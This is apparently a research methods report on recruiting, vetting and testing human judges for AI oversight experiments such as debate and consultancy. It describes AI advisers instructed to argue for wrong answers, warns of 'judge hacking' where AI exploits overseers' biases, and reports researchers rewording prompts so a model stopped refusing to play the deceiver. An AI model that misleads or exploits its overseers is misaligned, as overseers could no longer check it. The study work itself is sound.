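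The human scores on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark's best-known subset, need careful treatment because its 198 questions were selected using the same people's answers. According to Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, Diamond contains only questions that expert validators answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly. This selection raises the experts' score and caps the non-experts' score at one third, even if a new group of non-experts might do better. A team that wants a fair baseline on Diamond therefore has to test new people.

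AI models have since overtaken GPQA's experts. LabIndex, an unsigned index of benchmarks, lists 94.1% on Diamond for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in June 2026, compared with 81.3% for experts on the same subset. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calls GPQA "clearly saturated". GPQA's human results are still good evidence of the difference between people inside and outside a field, but experts of this kind can no longer check a leading model's answers just by giving their own, because when they disagree with the model on a Diamond question, the model is more often right.

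### Finding and checking the experts

Teams first need to choose a recruitment channel. Faas and colleagues approached psychology researchers and former course tutors at their own universities. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard benchmark discussed below, drew its reviewers from leading research universities in the United States. Teams can also write to hospital departments, professional societies or researchers who have recently published in the exact subfield. People recruited through these channels are hard to impersonate because they have colleagues and public records. They may also know the research team or the question writers, so the team should ask about such ties. Xu and colleagues recruited evaluators from outside their laboratory and its collaborators.

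Companies that supply expert labour can find people faster. Mercor, founded in 2023, finds professionals who write and grade training data for AI developers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that applicants to such companies first sit a video interview run by an AI avatar. The software judges technical depth, counts hesitations such as "um" and measures words per minute. Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. This low rate shows that many people apply, but it isn't evidence of competence unless we know what the interview rewards. The interview may screen out excellent chemists who speak haltingly, and applicants trade advice on Reddit about how to pass.

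凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report in Chinese, follows one recruit through Mercor's hiring process. After an AI interviewer asked about her CV, she received an offer that required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. These measures give the client some protection, but a research team that hires through such a company still needs to know which credentials the background check covered, because a criminal record check does not verify a medical licence.

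Credential checks have to establish that the qualification exists and that it belongs to the applicant. A team can confirm that it exists by searching the licensing body's register or writing to the university at an address the candidate did not provide. The team also needs a live conversation and photo ID to confirm the applicant's identity, which is the check that recent fraud has mostly exploited.

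Forbes' *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi*, published in Croatian, describes two kinds of fraud at Mercor. Former employees said a manager on the Anthropic account had taken on his brother and father as "experts" and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Mercor said it had recovered the money and that clients had lost nothing. Five former employees also said there had been suspicions since November 2024 that North Korean operatives were working for the company under stolen identities. One reviewer of video interviews expected to see a candidate at home but saw an office full of people wearing identical headsets, and another candidate's video showed the same room from a different angle. Mercor later set up an anti-fraud team and now uses Persona, an identity-checking company.

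The suspected operatives had a reputation as some of the best programmers on the platform. They would have passed a trial task, and a search for the stolen name could have turned up the real person's degree. Their answers in an oversight experiment might have been right, but the published description of the participants would have been false, and nobody could have recruited a similar group to repeat the study.

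Some impostors also pay a real person to pass the identity check. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters dealt with a man who sold accounts on Outlier, another AI-training platform. He started opening one through an internet connection that appeared to be in a Spanish home, using a Spanish accomplice's phone number. The reporters ended the experiment when Outlier asked the accomplice to upload his photo ID. If he had uploaded it, the ID would have been genuine, but a stranger would have done the work. A single check at the start cannot prevent this, so a team should repeat a short video call before important sessions. Even video is becoming less reliable. *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that expert networks, which sell clients conversations with specialists, are adding questions meant to trip up AI avatars.

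Identity checks also put honest experts at risk. After a breach at Mercor, the hacking group Lapsus$ posted samples of what it said was stolen data, including videos of contractors talking to the company's AI systems. Biometric Update warns that stolen biometric data and images of identity documents make deepfake fraud easier. A research team can limit the damage from a breach by recording who checked each identity document and when, then deleting its copy.

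The next step is to match experts to questions by subfield. The simplest method is to show candidates the questions without the answers and have them mark each one as inside, near or outside their specialty. The team can then assign questions based on these marks and recruit more people for any that nobody has claimed. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), two licensed medical professionals reviewed three sets of medical questions. A licence is a much better credential than general research experience, but two people cannot specialise in everything a medical exam covers.

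A trial task should resemble the job. Candidates for work on the answer key could receive ten questions with proposed answers, one of them deliberately wrong, and explain in writing what they would change. Someone who approves all ten is probably deferring to the key. Candidates for judging could work through a short AI argument, which would show whether they can question it without redoing the whole task.

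Scheduling depends on a realistic estimate of the work. Xu and colleagues told their three evaluators to read complete manuscripts, and each evaluator assessed all 81. Based on the average length of each system's output, that is roughly 4,200 pages per person, or 140 hours of reading at two minutes a page. People with other jobs will either skim that much material or spread it over months, so a paper should report how long they actually spent.

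Commercial suppliers can deliver people at very short notice, but the recruits also get little notice of new work or cancellations. The recruit in 凤凰网's report had her first project suspended after two days and then cancelled. Her next offer came with a training session on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after signing. Few practising doctors could accept that, so a team that demands instant availability selects for people who need the work. Short tasks that experts can do in their own time give the team more experts to choose from, and one or two spare experts can cover for those who miss sessions.

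### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose an experiment uses questions with two possible answers, and the key is wrong on 8% of them. A judge who is always right will disagree with the key on those questions and score 92%. More generally, if a judge's true accuracy is $a$ and the key is wrong on a share $e$ of the questions, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)\,e$$

as long as the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in the key. The first term counts questions where both are right. The second counts questions where both are wrong, for which the judge gets undeserved credit.

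A faulty key also makes differences between protocols look smaller. If judges are right 80% of the time after a debate and 70% after consultancy, the faulty key lowers these figures to 75.2% and 66.8%. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 8.4, so researchers need about 56% more judgments to detect it with the same confidence. Judges who guess score 50% under either key, but the faulty key understates a protocol more the better it works. When the key is wrong about a debate question, the "honest" debater has to defend the wrong answer, and a judge who rejects that answer counts as deceived.

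Epoch AI estimated that about 8% of GPQA's questions may be invalid, according to LabIndex, a company that compares AI models. Reviewers found more disagreement in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which Artificial Analysis, another such company, describes as 2,500 expert-vetted questions. After experts reviewed its public questions and the original authors had a chance to reply to objections, the final estimate of expert disagreement was 15.4%. On a subset about biology, chemistry and health, the estimate was about 18%, but it rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Published error rates therefore depend partly on how many reviewers have to object.

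Reviewers have found worse problems in physics benchmarks. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited 202 text-only physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. It attributed 86 of 98 rejected results to faulty questions or answer keys, 4 to the automatic grader, and only 8 to the model. Excluding the 86 faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%. The reviewers also found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in a separate condensed matter set, which experts had also written.

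That jump in the score calls for caution because auditing only rejected answers misses questions where the model and the answer key share a mistake. Removing only questions that a model failed will also raise its score, even when the reviewers are too generous. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, reduces this bias by sending experts both the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that all 21 models answered correctly. However, its reviewers belonged to the group that wrote the benchmark and may have known whose question they were judging.

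AI models can help find suspicious questions, but experts still have to decide which ones need correcting. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on Islamic scholarship, automatic signals such as disagreement between two AI graders flagged 462 questions. An expert panel corrected 112 and left the other 350 unchanged, so about three quarters of the flags were false. *From Small to Large* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 to audit a set of medical questions. The auditor was not shown the other models' answers or how many of them had answered correctly, and a second reviewer was instructed to defend the published answer key. Of 612 questions, 125 remained suspect, and removing them raised every model's score by two to three points. Because an AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the models it grades, those 125 are best treated as candidates for review by clinicians.

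Larger panels reduce error if their members make different mistakes. Suppose each expert is right on 83% of two-option questions. An answer key from one expert is wrong on 17% of questions, while a key decided by the majority of three experts working independently is wrong on about 8%. If the team keeps only the questions on which all three agree, the error falls below 1%, but it loses 42% of its questions, usually the hard ones on which oversight matters most. Experts who trained together or discussed the questions first are likely to share mistakes, so adding more of them helps less.

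For some questions, even a large panel of experts cannot produce a reliable answer key. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may differ. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, so a panel of them might well have agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. An oversight experiment can only measure accuracy on questions whose answers somebody can establish, so good results on exam questions are weaker evidence about judging open-ended research.

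### Experts who only rule answers out

Some problems cross so many fields that nobody can give the full answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be confident that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from such partial judgments.

Each question has $K$ options, and each option belongs to a different specialist. For every question the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask only whether the answer is the option in that person's field. A yes settles the question. A no rules out one option and leaves the others open. The researchers then count the share $\hat q$ of ruled-out options that the AI had avoided choosing. This share overstates accuracy, because a wrong AI can also avoid the ruled-out option by choosing a different wrong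 one. The correction is

$$\hat A = (K-1)\,\hat q - (K-2)$$

where $\hat A$ is the estimated accuracy. With four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of $3 \times 0.9 - 2$, or 70%. The formula works because the random choice of specialist makes every wrong option equally likely to be the one ruled out.

A ruled-out option carries less information than a full answer, so the method needs more of them. To match the precision of $n$ full answers, researchers need

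$$n\left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right)$$

ruled-out options, where $A$ is the AI's true accuracy. With four options and 70% accuracy, that means 386 rejections in place of 100 full answers. With 16 options and 20% accuracy it means 7,100. The method therefore suits questions with few options and a fairly accurate AI. Researchers can also combine rejections with whatever full answers they have, giving more weight to the more precise estimate.

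Yin and colleagues tested the formula on benchmarks with known answers. On 300 medical exam questions, the estimate of a model's accuracy from simulated rejections was 92.67%, close to the 92.66% measured on the full set. The estimate was less stable than one from 300 full answers, with a standard deviation of 2.67 points instead of 1.48. The estimates fluctuated much more on Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from.

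All these rejections came from the answer keys, so the experiments show that the mathematics works but not that real specialists would reject options reliably. In the example with four options and 70% accuracy, the estimate would fall from 70% to 61% if 5% of the rejections wrongly ruled out the correct answer. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or uncertain and that their fields may overlap, and they suggest existing extensions of the method for such cases.

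Each specialist has to know only one field, which makes credentials and test scores much easier for recruiters to interpret, but the team needs more kinds of specialist. The same formula could estimate the average accuracy of human judges who choose among several options. However, it cannot identify which of an individual judge's answers were right, so it can't be used to give bonuses or feedback for each question. It also saves no work in a debate between two answers, because an expert who can reject one has already identified the other as correct.

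## Qualification tests

Most judges in oversight experiments have no degree or licence for a recruiter to check, so researchers test their ability instead. A qualification test is a short task, usually paid, that determines who may join the study. Candidates typically read instructions, answer a few questions whose answers the team knows, and must reach a pass mark. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a review of how researchers build labelled datasets, recommends these tests for contractors as well as crowd workers.

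### What a test measures

People may fail a reading test because they never looked at the passage, because they read well in Spanish but not in English, or because they reasoned badly about what they read. The score doesn't show which reason applies. That may not matter to a team that wants to exclude all of these people, but readers of the results will want to know whether the test removed careless people or people with weak English.

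Qualification tests partly measure general care or ability. *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (2020) found that workers who had passed a test were more accurate at labelling data than untested workers, even when the test covered a different kind of task. The improvement was larger on the harder of the study's two tasks.

A test is less informative about whether participants will stay diligent through a long study. Candidates know they are being tested and often earn a bonus for passing, so the score shows what they can do when they try. Someone who concentrates for ten minutes to qualify for well-paid work may still skim debates late in the study.

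When a question has no correct answer, a team can test only whether candidates agree with someone else's judgment. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) used human annotators to compare AI responses. The team screened applicants with ten comparisons on which four in-house annotators had agreed unanimously, leaving out any that were easy to decide. Applicants had to agree with the in-house annotators more than 85% of the time, with "neither" counting as half an agreement. The team also read applicants' reasons for their choices, and selected 29 of 1,000 applicants. Reading the reasons was useful because someone choosing at random between the two responses has about a 1% chance of matching at least nine of the ten answers. If all 1,000 applicants had chosen at random, about 11 would have reached the required score.

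### Approval-rate filters

Before giving a test, teams that recruit on MTurk usually filter workers by approval rate and number of completed tasks. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) required 98% approval and at least 5,000 completed tasks. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022), which recruited workers to rate document summaries, required 99% approval, more than 1,000 approved tasks and a location in the United States.

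An approval rate is more informative alongside the number of tasks completed, since 98% approval can reflect one rejection in 50 tasks or a hundred in 5,000. But if only one requester in fifty rejects bad work, a person who submits only bad work still has a 98% approval rate.

Many unsuitable people pass these filters. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 62 of 200 workers failed an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select specific answers. In Parrish and colleagues' study, 151 of 400 failed a short reading test. Neither team tested workers below its cut-offs, so these results don't show whether the excluded workers would have done worse. Peer and colleagues found that approval rates did not predict data quality, and Kay did not get better data from experienced workers. Both findings suggest that the filters achieve little by themselves.

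Amazon also sells access to "Masters", workers it has selected for their record on the platform. In *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, Masters did well on the easier task but were the least accurate group on the harder one. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* first required the Masters label and then dropped it.

### The reading tests used by Parrish and colleagues

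Judges in the single-turn study had 90 seconds to decide which of two answers about a long story was correct. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, the story with selected quotations, or the story with quotations and an argument for each answer.

To qualify, workers read five passages of 105 to 184 words and answered two four-option questions about each. The test took eight to ten minutes and paid $2, plus $1 for passing. Of the 400 people who took it, 249 passed and 194 went on to judge.

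This test measures careful reading of short texts. It doesn't measure how quickly someone can search a 5,000-word story or how well they resist persuasive falsehoods, though the judging task required both skills. Parrish and colleagues had used a more realistic test for an earlier group of judges, whose verdicts determined the argument writers' bonuses. Candidates for that group read a 3,500-word passage and answered 15 questions, and were paid $5 plus a $3 bonus. Of 140 candidates, 77 scored above 85%.

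Those 77 then tried the timed judging task, with extra catch trials, which are easy items that anyone paying attention should get right. To pass, they had to beat chance in at least two of the three conditions and miss no more than one catch trial. Sixty-eight did enough of the work to be considered, and 57 passed.

Test payments and bonuses come to about $4 per qualified judge for the short test and $19 for the long one, excluding platform fees and wages for the trial judging. Zhang and colleagues spent about $43 per qualified worker, including fees, because only 26 of their 200 candidates passed the test and 12 completed a longer trial. Their test paid the equivalent of $2 an hour, which may be one reason so many did badly.

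Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired judges on Upwork for a follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Applicants answered two writing prompts, one of which asked for a short, persuasive story about their favourite fruit. The team rated 56 of 144 applicants as strong hires and took the 32 with the most relevant work experience, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. After a pilot, the 16 who performed best continued to the main task.

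### What a pass mark of nine out of ten does

With only ten questions, some good judges fail by bad luck and some mediocre ones pass by good luck. If a judge answers each question correctly with probability $p$, and one question's result doesn't affect another's, the chance of getting at least nine right is

$$P(\text{pass}) = 10\,p^9(1-p) + p^{10}$$

The first term is the chance of exactly one mistake, which can fall on any of the ten questions, and the second is the chance of a perfect score. The table applies the same calculation to the 15-question test, where scoring above 85% requires 13 correct answers, and to a hypothetical 30-question test.

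| True accuracy | At least 9 of 10 | At least 13 of 15 | At least 27 of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing among four options) | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 70% | 15% | 13% | 1% |
| 80% | 38% | 40% | 12% |
| 90% | 74% | 82% | 65% |
| 95% | 91% | 96% | 94% |

Only about 3 in 100,000 people who guess would pass the ten-question test, largely because each question has four options. With two options, about 1 in 100 would pass, so a test should offer four even if the main task offers two.

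The same test is much worse at telling a good judge from a fairly good one. If half the candidates have a true accuracy of 80% and half have 95%, 29% of those who pass belong to the weaker half. Using 30 questions with the same required percentage reduces this to 12%. Allowing a second attempt weakens the short test further, because a judge with 80% accuracy has a 61% chance of passing at least one of two attempts.

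Parrish and colleagues describe their pass mark as accuracy "above the threshold of 90%". Read literally, this requires all ten answers to be right, so a judge with 80% accuracy would pass 11% of the time and one with 95% accuracy only 60%. The actual pass rate of 62% is consistent with a pass mark of nine if all candidates were 87% accurate, or of ten if they were all 95% accurate. The real odds differ somewhat from those in the table because the two questions on each passage share a text, so someone who misreads it may miss both.

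### Selecting judges without an answer key

A team that selects judges for their correct answers uses information it would not have in the situation it wants to study, where nobody can check the AI. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) therefore avoided using the answers to their hard questions when choosing judges.

The initial candidates were 30 fluent English speakers whom Pareto.AI had vetted for general reasoning. In the first week they judged 24 easy questions about magazine articles, split equally between debate and consultancy, with and without the chance to question the AI. They saw the right answer after each question. In the second week they judged 24 hard questions about science-fiction stories and were not shown the answers.

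The team then scored each person on how often they agreed with the consensus, and rated their written explanations high, medium or low. It removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement and everyone whose explanations were rated low, leaving 21 judges. A quarter of 30 is seven or eight people, so the team can have removed only one or two for their explanations alone.

Agreement with the majority is a workable substitute for accuracy if the majority is usually right. Because the majority's answers act as an imperfect answer key, the earlier formula for a faulty key gives the share of two-option questions on which a judge agrees with the majority, as long as the judge's mistakes are independent of the majority's. If the majority is right 90% of the time, an 80% judge agrees with it on 74% of questions and a 95% judge on 86%, so the better judge is easy to identify. If the majority is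 right only 60% of the time, the figures are 56% and 59%, and 24 questions are far too few to show the difference. If the majority is right less than 50% of the time, the worse judge agrees with it more often, so the team would keep the worse judge.

Shared mistakes can produce the selection bias that Irving and Askell warned about. If a skilful liar fools most judges on 4 of the 24 questions, someone who answers every question correctly agrees with the majority on 20, while someone who makes the same four mistakes and no others agrees on all 24. Selecting judges by agreement would rank the second person higher, although a safety researcher would rather have the first.

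Khan and colleagues later compared workers' agreement with the majority to their accuracy, and the two measures ranked the workers very similarly. This is reassuring about these workers, but the similarity is partly automatic because both scores came from the same judgments. If the majority was right on 22 of the 24 questions, nobody's agreement score could differ from their accuracy by more than two questions. The comparison therefore shows that the majority was usually right, but not that agreement in the second week predicted accuracy in the main experiment. The team could not check this for the workers it had removed.

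Random assignment of advisers may also have affected the scores. In the main experiment, each lone adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer, and Khan and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to compare individual judges' skill at consultancy. If the filtering week worked the same way, about one candidate in five would have met at least eight dishonest advisers among their twelve. Those candidates would probably have made more mistakes, and so disagreed with the consensus more often, than equally skilled candidates who met fewer dishonest advisers.

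High agreement among workers can't replace a comparison with outside judgments. Zhang and colleagues asked the workers who had passed their test, and three researchers in the field, to rate how well summaries captured the important points of a document. The best-matched pair of workers had a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.55, compared with 0.27 for the researchers. But when the team later compared a subset of the workers' ratings with expert judgments, the match was worse than expected, and the team concluded that the workers needed more training in correctness. The mismatch doesn't prove that the workers were wrong, because people can reasonably differ to some extent about which points in a document are important.

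Agreement with the other judges is good enough for removing the worst judges from a group that is mostly right, but it is a poor way to find the best ones and unsafe when the AI may have fooled most of the group. Khan and colleagues had the judges' explanations, but their rule removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement, however good their reasons. A team could instead read the dissenters' explanations before removing anyone, and keep those who noticed something the others missed.

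### How much selection improves accuracy

Selection only helps if people who do well on the test also do well on the task. Statisticians measure this link with a correlation, $r$, which is 0 when the test score says nothing about later performance and 1 when it predicts it perfectly. On a bell curve, people in the top half score on average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) The expected advantage of that half on another task is

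$$\text{gain} \approx 0.8\,r$$

standard deviations. For the top tenth, the multiplier is about 1.75.

Parrish and colleagues measured how well a judge's accuracy in one condition of the single-turn study predicted accuracy in another.

| Conditions compared | Correlation | Gain from keeping the top half |
|---|---|---|
| Story alone, and story with quotations and arguments | 0.43 | 0.34 standard deviations |
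| Story alone, and story with quotations | 0.30 | 0.24 standard deviations |
| Story with quotations, and story with quotations and arguments | 0.15 | 0.12 standard deviations |

If judges' measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, keeping the top half raises average accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Keeping the top tenth raises it by 3 to 8 points, but the team has to test ten people for each one it keeps.

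The two most similar conditions have the lowest correlation, which suggests that these correlations are quite noisy. All the judges had already passed the reading test, which probably removed some of the differences between them, so a test could help more in an unscreened pool. But a written test resembles the judging task less than the three conditions resemble each other, which would reduce the benefit.

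Research on other tasks also suggests small gains. *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016), in which crowd workers looked for bugs in software, found a Kendall's tau of 0.13 between test scores and later correct answers. That corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.2 if both scores follow bell curves. Test scores still separated accurate from inaccurate workers better than their professions did. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, selecting people by screening tests modestly improved accuracy on a real-world task, and averaging several people's decisions improved it further.

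The same arithmetic applies to the 16 judges whom Parrish and colleagues kept for the two-turn study. In any pilot, some of the people who score in the top half were lucky rather than good. With a correlation of 0.43, the group will probably keep less than half of its lead over the average in the main task. A team should therefore measure its judges' unaided accuracy again after selecting them, because their test scores will overstate their ability.

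Training may help as much as selection. Judges in the single-turn study got immediate feedback, and their accuracy rose by about 4 points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. *POQue* (2022), which collected crowd workers' interpretations of events in stories, avoided custom qualification tests because they can exclude capable people who misunderstand the task at first. Giving feedback instead allowed the project to keep workers who improved. Letting candidates practice before the test, as Khan and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem.

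### What a strict test costs

A strict qualification test can leave less room for the protocol to improve accuracy. In the single-turn study, everyone had brief access to the story, so a very fast reader could sometimes find the answer without help. If the test selects for such readers, unaided accuracy rises towards that of someone with unlimited time. The two participants whom Bowman and colleagues removed are an extreme example of this ceiling effect.

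An experiment without a qualification test partly measures participants' carelessness. Judges who guess score about 50% under any two-choice protocol, so if they make up a share $c$ of the sample, the measured difference between protocols is $1-c$ times the real difference.

An invented example compares the two problems. Suppose experts score 90%, and a protocol closes half the gap between a judge's unaided accuracy and 90%. Attentive judges score 60% unaided, and very strong ones score 80%. In an untested pool, 30% of judges guess, which is about the share that failed Zhang and colleagues' attention check. The last column gives the number of judgments needed to detect the improvement, relative to the number needed with the light test.

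| Selection | Unaided accuracy | With the protocol | Improvement | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 57% | 67.5% | 10.5 points | 2.2 times as many |
| Light test that removes guessers | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 1 |
| Strict test that admits only very strong judges | 80% | 85% | 5 points | 6 times as many |

In this example, the strict test is worse than no test. Khan and colleagues partly correct for the ceiling by reporting the "performance gap recovered", which is the improvement over unaided judges divided by the gap between unaided judges and experts. It is 50% for both the light and the strict test. But the same measurement error in the improvement changes the result three times as much when the gap is 10 points as when it is 30.

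The ceiling problem is much smaller if the judges can't see the source. Reading ability barely helps people answer questions about a story they can't read, so a strict test hardly changes unaided accuracy and may raise accuracy with the protocol. Strong judges may make better use of a debate. When Khan and colleagues used language models as judges on 400 questions, more capable models did clearly better with debate but barely better with consultancy, so debate's lead grew. These models probably differed in ability far more than people just above and below a pass mark do, but the result is a reason not to assume that screening always hides a protocol's benefits.

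Strict tests also narrow the population the results apply to. A study of people who answered nine of ten reading questions correctly is weak evidence about an ordinary annotation workforce, and even weaker evidence about customers who check a chatbot's answers.

A light test is better for most experiments. Its questions should resemble the judging task and be easy for people who have done the reading, but hard to pass by guessing. A strict test makes sense when the target overseers are a hand-picked group, or when the researchers want to know whether any human can make the protocol work. With either test, the team can record every score and report accuracy separately for people who barely passed and people who made no mistakes, since a single average would hide a benefit limited to the second group.

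## Screening for what judges already know or believe

A judge who already knows the answers is no use to an oversight experiment, even if she reads carefully and passes every qualification test. She will be right whatever the AI writes, so her verdict provides no evidence about the protocol. Researchers therefore screen for prior knowledge as well as ability. Some also screen for opinion, because a judge who is sure of something false is harder to persuade of the right answer than one who has no view.

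Suppose that a share $k$ of the judges know the answer and ignore the AI, while the others reach an accuracy of $a$ with its help. The measured accuracy is

$$k + (1-k)\,a$$

If 30% of judges already know the answer, and two protocols bring the others to 75% and 60% accuracy, the study will report 82.5% and 72%. Both protocols look better than they are, and the difference between them shrinks from 15 percentage points to 10.5.

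The judges' unaided score gives some warning of this. In the example, it would be 65% on two-choice questions. But a score of 50% doesn't prove that the judges are ignorant, because a group in which half know the answer and half firmly believe the wrong one scores the same as a group in which everyone guesses. To tell these groups apart, researchers have to ask how confident the judges are, or what they believe about the wider subject.

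A judge with a mistaken belief has to abandon it before she can accept the right answer, whereas a judge with no opinion only needs information. The dishonest debater can tell the mistaken judge what she already thinks. Studying mistaken judges is also more realistic, because people who oversee AI systems will have opinions about medicine, politics and much else. Carro and colleagues warn that advanced systems may learn to exploit such biases, a failure known as "judge hacking".

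### Three ways to get a knowledge gap

Researchers can recruit people who lack a skill, choose topics that few people know about, or hide a text from the judges, as Michael and colleagues did. Recruiting people without a skill is closer than hiding a text to the situation that worries safety researchers, because these judges can see the whole problem and still not understand it. Choosing obscure topics lets a team recruit from a general pool without asking about anyone's training. But questions on obscure topics mostly test knowledge of facts, which judges can look up far more easily than they can acquire a skill.

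Researchers at New York University recruited five non-programmers as judges for the programming pilots. The judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the program would produce. GPT-4 had written the wrong outputs and made them plausible. The judges could also search the web but rarely did, visiting fewer than one website on average.

The researchers used consultancy partly to check whether the knowledge gap was real. If judges are right with probability $h$ when the lone adviser is honest and $d$ when it is dishonest, their accuracy is

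$$\frac{h+d}{2}$$

If half the advisers are honest, judges who believe 90% of advisers, whether honest or not, score 50%. Judges who believe 90% of honest advisers but only 20% of dishonest ones score 85%, which means the AI evidently can't take advantage of their ignorance. Judges' accuracy in consultancy was high, although the team had wanted it to be low.

The team had tried to make the lies more convincing. After a first pilot with GPT-4 Turbo, it switched to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help when its instructions included any hint of misleading people. The researchers removed those hints and gave the dishonest advisers a doctored step-by-step record of the program running, but this made little difference. When they dropped the project, they did not count the outcome as evidence against debate, because the dishonest advisers had failed to fool even people who couldn't code.

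That reading is sensible, but it rests on very little data. In each pilot, every judge completed only two debates and two consultancies, drawn from the same four questions. Even nine correct verdicts in a pilot's ten consultancies would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 55% to nearly 100%. The pilots do establish that, as well as judges screened for ignorance, the experiment needs an AI that can and will exploit that ignorance.

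### Mainstream and sceptical judges

Researchers who want judges with opinions need a topic on which people disagree even though the facts are established. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used COVID-19. The team surveyed 650 people on Prolific about their beliefs in several phases and kept 68, of whom 34 held views that matched the scientific consensus and 34 were sceptics. The team recorded their views on the origin of the virus, vaccines and masks, and details such as age, education and politics. The team chose to make the two groups equal, so their sizes don't show how common scepticism is.

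The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o screened the claims on criteria such as the plausibility of the false versions, and the researchers then made the final selection by hand. One true claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who firmly believes in masks might reject it because it sounds anti-mask.

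Judges first gave a verdict and a confidence rating. They then spent about 11 minutes questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and gave a second verdict. After removing poor-quality work, the team had 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
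| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. Consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptical judges better, so debate's lead over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant).

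Mainstream judges trusted the lone adviser more than sceptics did. According to the published counts, they ended with the adviser's answer in 78% of sessions, compared with 67% for sceptics. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges switched to the wrong answer 61% of the time and sceptics 39% of the time. This may be because people who doubt official advice on COVID-19 are also slower to believe a chatbot, but the experiment can't show whether that is the reason.

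Mainstream judges moved from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions under both debate and consultancy. They abandoned a right answer in 23% of consultancies but only 9% of debates, which accounts for debate's entire 15-point lead. Having an opponent mainly helped these judges by stopping a single persuasive adviser from talking them out of right answers.

A study with only mainstream judges would have reported an advantage three times as large as a study with only sceptics. But the evidence that the groups really differ is fairly weak. A statistical model that allowed for the same person judging several claims estimated that debate's effect on the odds of a correct verdict, relative to consultancy, was 1.55 times as large for one group as for the other. The 95% interval was 0.87 to 2.74, which includes 1, or no difference.

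The judges also differed somewhat between the two protocols. Participants averaged 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates, which implies that about 68 people contributed consultancies and about 51 contributed debates. Their accuracy before the sessions was similar, at 61.4% and 63.2%, so the difference in judges probably had little effect on the overall result.

When assessing the claims unaided, the sceptics scored only 2 to 4 points lower than the mainstream judges. The survey had sorted people by their general outlook, which predicted little about whether they would be right on a specific claim. Sceptical judges are therefore a poor stand-in for people who firmly believe the wrong answer.

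The judges' confidence ratings give more direct evidence about firmly held mistakes. When judges began with a wrong answer and low confidence, debate corrected them 62% of the time. When they began wrong with confidence above 70 out of 100, debate corrected them only 33% of the time, compared with 42% for consultancy. The difference between protocols could easily be chance, but the study offers no evidence that debate is better than a single adviser at correcting firmly held mistakes. Debate did better at protecting confident judges who began with the right answer. They abandoned it in 13% of debates and 27% of consultancies.

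The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges with mainstream and sceptical views on climate change. It reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate change. Debate's lead was 10 points on COVID-19, so it was presumably nearer 4 on climate. A team planning a similar study therefore shouldn't count on an effect as large as the COVID-19 one.

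### Judges with weak beliefs about obscure topics

Carro and colleagues wanted judges who held weak beliefs about the topics, with about half the judges right and half wrong. They recruited about 690 people on Prolific whose first language was English and whose approval rate was 95%, and kept 507 responses across five experiments. The others failed an attention check, finished too quickly, or were randomly removed by a script from an over-represented belief group.

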